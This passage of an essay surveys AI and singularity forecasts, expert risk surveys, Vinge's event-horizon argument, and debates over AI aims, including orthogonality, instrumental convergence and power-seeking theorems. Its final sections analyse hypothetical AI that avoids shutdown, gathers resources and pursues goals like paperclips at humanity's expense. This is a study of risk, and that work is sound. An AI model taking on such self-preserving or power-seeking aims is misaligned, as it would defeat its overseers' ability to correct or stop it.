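The agreement on 2028 and 2029 is weak evidence because the forecasts are not fully independent. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces Legg's date to a 2011 blog post, but Legg has said that he formed his view after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg and Hassabis have also worked together since 2010.

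Every predicted date for a singularity that has passed, including von Foerster's, was wrong. This does not show that a singularity is far off, because any date that passes before the event must be wrong. In 1968, a year before the first moon landing, every expired forecast of the landing was wrong too.

### Always about twenty years away

Predictions of human-level AI have the same problem, but a large collection of them can still show how people choose their dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

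The predicted dates often differed by half a century. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work seem important but is too distant for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The joke seems to be wrong, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

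The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made it. They apparently mistook a column about how people reached their predictions for a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil and Good were among those who appeared as both experts and non-experts.

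Armstrong then compared the actual groups and found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers, and 13% for everyone else. The groups differ, although the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

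The database also over-represents people who wanted to publish a date. The few known public predictions from before 1980 were mostly too early. But in the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed computer scientists, about ten times as many people as made those predictions, and their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted this whole survey as one prediction. The wild optimism often attributed to early AI researchers may therefore have been limited to those who made public forecasts.

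There is still good reason to expect experts to do badly at this task. People get better at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the first human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that the results of steady work, such as cheaper computer chips, are much easier to predict than when someone will have a new idea. A forecast based on chips therefore depends on the assumption that AI needs no new ideas. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), found that models did better than expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident.

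Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012 they suggested that the problem's age was a hint that nobody was about to solve it. This was right for 14 years, until the proof of November 2026. A rule like that works well until the year of the breakthrough, but it can't show when one is close.

In 2005, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away, and in 2011, Legg's date of 2028 was 17 years away. Both fit the cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead. But both men kept their dates as the years passed, whereas someone who always said "twenty years" would now be saying 2046.

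### How older lists of predictions scored

Lists of predictions about many technologies give a better test, because some of the predictions have come true. In 1999, Kurzweil published such lists for 2009 and 2019, which other people later scored. Karnofsky summarises the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. For 2009, the scorers judged about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, they judged 52% flatly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Because Kurzweil wrote both lists in the same year, this is fairly good evidence that his forecasts got worse at longer range. They also put developments too early overall, which matters because his date for the singularity comes from the same way of thinking.

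Professional futurists did about as well over 33 years. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In a 2002 paper, Richard Albright found that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, took Kahn and Wiener to be 90% to 95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. That level of confidence would mean they expected only five to ten misses. They did much better on computers and communications, where Albright's judges considered about 80% of the forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

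Karnofsky wanted to avoid choosing people who were famous for having been right, so he picked three science fiction writers known for their stories: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had the research firm Arb search their essays, books and interviews, but not their fiction. Arb found 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and hired people to score the predictions. These are the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding those too ambiguous to score. The last column also leaves out predictions about what technology would be able to do.

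| Author | Correct, all predictions | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on technology than on its effects. Together they were right 51% of the time about technology and 35% of the time about the rest. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

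These percentages don't measure skill without accounting for how hard the predictions were. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel, but was right about only one of the 17 predictions that the scorers considered difficult. The scorers judged the difficulty decades later, knowing what had happened. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Counting the 69 ambiguous predictions as failures would lower the combined score from 44% to 37%.

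Karnofsky concluded that the record was mediocre but far from hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu examined past predictions in detail and concluded that futurists' record was quite bad (*Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*). He took this as a reason to doubt current attempts to predict the distant future. The two disagree partly because there is no agreed standard for a good score.

Muehlhauser doubted in 2019 that anyone could yet judge long-range forecasting. Old forecasts are often too vague to score and rarely include probabilities, and few studies compare them with a simple alternative, such as assuming that current trends will continue. He also found two more studies, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. Karnofsky points out that this difference is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. The scores can therefore rule out that long-range forecasts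 are always worthless, but they can't show how much better than guesswork the forecasts are.

### 2022 as seen from 1922

A 1922 forecast shows another weakness of such scores. The novelist W. L. George described the world of 2022 in the *New York Herald* that May, and Hackaday (2022) compared his article with the world as it was in 2022.

George was right that commercial flights would be commonplace, though he expected London to New York to take 12 hours rather than about eight. He foresaw wireless telephones, films with natural colour and sound, and less coal smoke. He also expected people to accept birth control and women to hold nearly any job, but thought a hundred years too short for full equality. His forecast of social change is impressive, since the science fiction writers found such change so difficult to predict. But he wrongly expected people to live in papier-mâché houses and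 enclosed cities and to eat meals as pills. He also predicted a population of 240 million Americans, when there were about 333 million.

George didn't mention computers, which changed more about life in 2022 than most of the things he predicted. Scoring his predictions one by one would still give him a respectable mark, because an invention he never thought of can't count as a wrong answer. Any score based only on what people predicted will miss such omissions, so the future tends to be more surprising than the score suggests.

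Hackaday's own prediction for 2122 was that AI might make some breakthroughs. It called existing AI little more than "a cheap parlor trick" compared with the intelligent computers of fiction, and said anything serious would have to be completely different. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022. Its successors, which use the same basic design, were solving famous mathematical problems by 2026.

### Forecasts that were too slow

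Many recent forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

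Todd included his own forecasts, most of which he made for a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
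| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The largest error concerned new mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving exercises with known answers and making original discoveries.

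He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. If scores grow by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks negligible.

The aggressive *AI 2027* scenario ran ahead of events on most measures, but it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress in 2025 went at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The 2025 figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives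 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Choosing different forecasts can reverse Todd's verdict. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 it had counted one success and four failures. The successful prediction was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People who follow only bold public claims would conclude that forecasters exaggerate, but panel members who had to answer a fixed set of questions mostly underestimated progress.

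Some of the failed predictions were close. The Ledger counts the forecast that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025 as a miss. At Anthropic the share was above 80% by May 2026, so for that company the forecast was early but not absurd.

### From eighteen months to several decades

Todd's comparison is strong evidence against the idea that predictions about AI are always too optimistic, but much weaker evidence about 2045 or 2100. Most of the errors happened for the same reason, that AI improved faster than expected, so his questions are not many separate tests. If progress had slowed during that period, the same forecasters could have looked too optimistic on nearly every question.

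A small error in the predicted pace also causes a longer delay over a longer time span. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted speed, a development expected in 18 months arrives six months late, and one expected in 20 years arrives almost seven years late. Over 20 years, the pace itself can also change if funding, chips or ideas run short, or if AI speeds up its own development. An 18-month test can't show whether a forecaster is good at predicting such changes.

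The results also differ by subject. Most of Todd's panel correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment. In the older scores, by contrast, people predicted technology better than its effects. The length of the forecasts may explain the difference, since predicting little economic change is usually safe over 18 months but much riskier over 50 years.

If AGI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would lend only limited support to his prediction of a singularity in 2045. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is mostly a matter of forecasting progress in computing, which forecasters have done comparatively well. Predicting the singularity also requires forecasting how far human life will change, which they have more often got wrong.

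People will probably remember the forecasters who named the right year and forget the rest. The dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection are so widely scattered, with seven of them after 2100, that someone would look farsighted almost whenever human-level AI arrived. George's article may have had a similar advantage. Readers in 2022 had reason to share it because so much of it was right, while hundreds of duller or sillier depictions of the future remain unscored in the archives.

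## Whether the outcome can be predicted, and what forecasters say

Vinge argued that people can't know what the world will be like after machines surpass them. If he was right, no one can know whether a singularity will be good or disastrous, even with a perfect forecast of its date.

### Vinge's claim in two strengths

The strong form of the event horizon claim is that people can know nothing about what happens once minds greater than theirs are at work. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. Five years later Hanson collected comments on the idea from other futurists, and in his replies Vinge made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the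 past".

If the strong form is true, nobody can foresee the outcome, so neither confident optimism nor confident doom is justified. Even odds would be unjustified too, because they depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who divides them into good and bad might give each a one-in-two chance, while someone who adds a neutral outcome might give each one in three. Total ignorance gives no reason to prefer either division. It also gives no reason to build such machines carefully, since nobody could know that care made a good outcome more likely.

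Vinge did not accept that last consequence. He wrote in 1993 that people are free to set the "initial conditions", which he compared to the small pushes that start an avalanche, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear. His view makes sense only if people can predict something about which initial conditions lead to better outcomes.

Hanson objected that a mind with human powers of thought could understand a greater one at least in outline, if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he had come to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's but has extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The mild form is much easier to defend, and it allows some predictions about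 the outcome.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The main argument for the strong form is that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it did. That is true, but people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player guessing the next move can only pick the best move they can see, so they would make the same guess for either grandmaster. They can still predict, with good reason, that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may not know where the driver will turn, but can be confident that the car will reach the airport.

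Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online reference work on AI theory, makes this more precise by comparing two chess machines. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same chances. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but they should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A bad-looking move from Deep Blue should worry its opponent, because it is probably better than it looks, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

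All of this depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. Yudkowsky likewise says that he can predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knows Kasparov's goals. A player's goals affect the result more when the player is more skilful. Suppose Kasparov gets the result he wants in 99% of his games against amateurs, but someone may have paid him to lose. If there is an 80% chance that he is playing to win, his chance of winning is about 79%. If there is a 50% chance that he is playing to win, his chance of winning is 50%. A player who gets the result he wants only 60% of the time would have a 56% chance of winning in the first case and a 50% chance in the second.

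A very capable machine would probably achieve its goals, which could be wonderful or terrible for people, so its intelligence alone is not evidence for either outcome. Chess is also a simple case, with fixed rules and only two players. If several superhuman systems with different goals competed, knowing that each was brilliant would help predict the result no more than it does when Kasparov plays someone equally good.

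### What might stay predictable

Some features of a world with superhuman minds may be easier to foresee than others:

- Physical limits would still apply. Unless today's physics is wrong, computers would need energy and no signal would travel faster than light.
- Incentives would matter for as long as several parties competed. Vinge used them to predict that no ban on superhuman AI would hold, because each advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever gets it first.
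- Conditions at the start might have lasting effects. They include who builds the first such systems, what aims those systems have, and whether anyone can check or stop them.

It would be much harder to predict particular inventions, the methods the machines would use, or what living among them would be like. If people merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects, they might not even be able to predict their own future wishes. Vinge thought that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and wondered what fellow feeling it could have with the person it had once been.

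Some of the predictable features are more useful than others for judging whether the outcome would be good. Physical limits rule out infinite wealth but allow both paradise and extinction. Incentives are more useful for predicting the race to build the machines than life afterwards. The judgment therefore depends mostly on the conditions at the start, which help only if the machines keep the same aims as they improve.

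### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Many people have made numerical forecasts anyway. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people with working email addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It is already dated, since the researchers answered less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

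The survey's respondents estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* would exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. Researchers were less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence existed, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty.

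The survey also asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. Each person divided 100% among five outcomes.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, people soon flourish far more than today) | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
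| Extremely bad (for example, humanity dies out) | 5% | 9% |

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But on average they gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of only 52%, barely more likely than not. Nearly half of the optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Earlier surveys gave broadly similar results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three on average. The equivalent mean in 2023 was 27%. Between 2016 and 2022, the median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%.

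### How the wording changes the answer

Small changes to the questions led to very different answers. Grace and colleagues gave different versions to randomly chosen groups of researchers, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

| What varied | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers named a year for each probability, or a probability for each year | 17 years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 34 years |
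| Machines could do all tasks, or all occupations | 50% chance by 2047 | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI caused extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, or because people couldn't control it | Median of 5% | Median of 10% |

The last two differences are hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, but researchers predicted that the second would come 69 years later. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. A third version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

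The format in which people give a probability can affect their estimate even more. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median chance of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did. Neither figure measures the risk. The researchers' median shows that many informed people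 take extinction seriously, but it can't show whether the risk is 1%, 5% or 20%.

### Why months of argument did not bring agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve forecasts through debate. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and general extinction risk. The organisers rewarded participants for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Grace and colleagues list each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

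| Group | Median | 95% range for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General extinction-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

After months of debate, the AI experts' median forecast was still eight times the superforecasters'. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the true gap may be smaller, but the participants had not converged.

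They agreed much more closely about whether AGI would arrive. One question in the tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed. The median probability was about 75% among the superforecasters and 87% among the five specialists who answered. The eightfold gap must therefore come mostly from different views of what AGI would do to people.

Superforecasters and specialists probably disagree in large part because they start from different evidence. Superforecasters often begin with how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Specialists are more likely to begin with how AI systems work and how they might fail. To raise an estimate of extinction risk from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. An argument alone is rarely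 evidence that strong, especially if the superforecaster has heard it before.

Each group also had a reason to discount the other. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions about the next few years, not the next eighty. The specialists knew more about the dangers, but people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it. An election result eventually shows which forecasters were right, but these forecasters had no result to learn from.

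### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts from computing, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also questions superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026 the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median date of 2050 for AGI.

For this question, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is an easier test than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but the predicted date is three years later than the one from 2023. The panel answered before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, so its next forecasts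 may give earlier dates. In the same question, the institute also asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI existed, and they might take years to agree.

LEAP had already misreported the answers to a question about its own panellists' opinions. Its first report in 2025 presented 23% as the chance that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that description. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the report after readers complained.

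### Why nobody can score these forecasts in time

Scoring past forecasts can show who is good at forecasting technology, as it did for Kurzweil and the science fiction writers. But scores for forecasts of a singularity's outcome would come too late to be useful, because people have to decide whether and how to build superhuman machines before they can see the result. If the machines caused extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

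Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle much either, because a forecaster who gave extinction a 5% chance would have been almost as right as one who gave it 0.38%. Rejecting the 5% estimate by the usual statistical standard would require about 60 such centuries without an extinction. People may also disagree about whether a forecast of a good outcome has come true. For example, if people lived for 500 years but machines made every important decision, some would consider the outcome good and others would not.

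Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecasts of AI's scores on tests of research skills were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on test scores is a reason to take seriously their views on what AI will soon be able to do, but it is hardly any evidence about what goals superhuman machines would have or how the people in charge of them would behave.

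### Altman on the eve of the singularity

In July 2026 Sam Altman said that people were already in the singularity and that it would be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In a podcast that the investment firm a16z released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

He was more guarded about the outcome in December. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". Altman gave no number, and "nothing goes wrong" is a demanding standard, so he could doubt this and still expect a good result overall. In the same conversation he predicted that AI would end the common cold and make society much richer. But the head of a company trying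 to automate AI research has little to gain from admitting such a doubt, so the admission is more informative than his optimism.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One of them, at a leading AI company, called the singularity "an event horizon" because they couldn't picture what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly. The sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some came through personal contacts.

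Altman's remedy resembles the mild form of Vinge's claim. He wants governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and make good predictions about the future. He thinks the limit need not be permanent, because people will become smarter too. Keeping the gap small might well make the outcome easier to predict. But Vinge's argument about incentives applies to such a limit as much as to a ban, since any company or country that secretly exceeded it could gain an advantage over those that obeyed.

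## Whether more intelligent machines would have good aims

How superintelligent machines would treat people depends largely on the machines' aims. An aim here means an outcome that a machine's choices reliably lead towards, whether or not the machine feels anything. People who expect good aims mostly rely on one of three arguments: that greater intelligence brings better morals, that developers will manage to build in the aims they want, or that people will merge with the machines.

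### Whether intelligence brings morality

The argument from intelligence to morality needs four premises:

1. There are moral facts, and a good enough reasoner can discover them.
2. Superintelligent machines would reason better than people, so they would know the moral facts better.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has an overriding motive not to do it.
4. Machines that acted on the moral facts would be good for people.

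In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) opposed this kind of optimism with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make it better at finding metal, running factories and predicting who might object. It could learn everything people believe about ethics and use that to forecast their behaviour. But it would still judge every plan by the number of paperclips, so it would use up the Earth and everyone on it if it could make more that way.

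The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. A follower of Immanuel Kant would reply that reason itself makes moral demands, so a fully rational machine that understood why killing is wrong would not kill.

Bostrom answered that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the kind of beliefs that motivate action. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

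This answer depends partly on a narrow definition of intelligence. It doesn't rule out that a machine with full moral understanding would behave well. But if machines can plan better than anyone without such understanding, people can't rely on intelligence alone to make them safe.

Chalmers reasoned that if Kant was right and intelligence went together with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion. He sympathised more with Hume, though he was not certain. If Kant was right, developers would also have less control over later machines, which might reject the values of earlier ones as irrational. Thorstad mentions that more intelligent machines might reason better about morals, but only "given suitable moral motivation", and whether they would have that motivation is the point in dispute. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) adds that a machine might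 be superintelligent in practice without having conscious goals, in which case Kant's argument would not apply to it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes another objection, based on biology. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth, so a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable account of animals, but AI systems get their aims from training. Even if they did acquire a drive to survive and grow, they could still harm people, as locusts do when they destroy crops.

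*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) suggests that machines might come to share human morals naturally, either by discovering moral facts or because morality evolves in similar ways in different kinds of agent. But Sekatskaya expects this to fail if people control the machines by coercion, because independent agents would not willingly keep norms that others used to suppress them. Her prediction assumes that the machines would value their independence, which is an assumption about their aims.

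The fourth premise is also doubtful. Chalmers pointed out that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, it might be objectively good for machines to replace humanity. A perfectly moral machine might then do so.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom wrote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, and it doesn't show that a paperclip maker is likely either. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but almost every book in a library makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose an AI's aims at random either, since they train it on human writing and reward it for helpful answers.

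Bostrom went beyond claims about what is possible when he said it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, than one with humanlike values. That was plausible in 2012, when it was natural to imagine a programmer writing the goal in code. Language models learn complicated human ideas from text, so it may now be no harder to give a machine the goal of being helpful than the goal of counting sand. But they also learn about fraud and cruelty from that text, and a model can learn what kindness is without aiming to be kind.

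### Why different aims might lead to similar behaviour

Even without knowing a machine's final goal, people may be able to predict some of the steps it would take towards that goal. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that would be present unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom developed this into *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He avoided the word "drive" because people can do something as a means without having a drive to do it, as when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

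Bostrom described five such means and some exceptions. The table applies them to a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi.

| Means | Why the machine would want it | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | It can't calculate after it stops running | An exact copy could do the job |
| Keeping its goal | A later version with another goal would stop calculating | Others would cooperate only if it adopted a different goal |
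| Greater intelligence | It could find better methods | It could get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | Faster computers produce more digits | The new technology would cost more than it gained |
| More resources | It could build more computers | Equally powerful rivals already held them |

Even a machine with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it miscounted, so it could use more resources to check, and then check again. Unless its goals penalized using resources or gave it something better to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

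This also weakens the hope that machines would treat people well because cooperation serves the machines' own goals. A machine that helped people only for that reason would stop when it found a better way to reach its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument runs together three claims of very different strength:

1. Power would be useful to agents with many different goals.
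2. Many intelligent agents would seek power.
3. Many intelligent agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but most of the reasons people give support only the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may want power without wanting to wipe out every rival, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

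Both examples show that wanting power doesn't have to lead to catastrophe. But they involve agents that care about others, at least a little, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not have that reason to hold back. So instrumental convergence is much more worrying for machines that give human welfare no weight than for machines whose aims are only slightly wrong.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

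*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of the argument into mathematics. It studies agents that always follow the best plan for collecting reward in a simplified world with a finite number of states, where a "reward function" gives each state a score. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many reward functions. It proves that in many such worlds, most reward functions make it best to keep options open, which usually means not shutting down.

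The proof depends on symmetry. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places, and it can stay in any of them forever. Its only goal is a high average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to shutdown and the three places, and shutdown gets the highest score in six of them. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases.

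The fraction of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown rises when a machine has more places to go. The original theorem showed that the fraction was at least half in one simple world, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. The later paper suggests that dying immediately may be best for the video-game character Pac-Man under only one reward function in a million.

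The theorems are correct, but they concern perfect planners and possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues left extending them to trained systems for future work. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent could avoid shutdown without taking anything from humanity.

He also gives an example where the same reasoning leads to an odd result. Suppose developers add a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, counting states is a poor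 guide to what an agent would do.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that most possible aims may not be ones an agent could easily have had. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but having more ways to harm her than to help her doesn't make the helper lucky not to be a criminal. This is a convincing reason not to treat a share of reward functions as a probability. The theorems still show that a machine needs fairly specific aims to accept being switched off, so its training would have to supply them.

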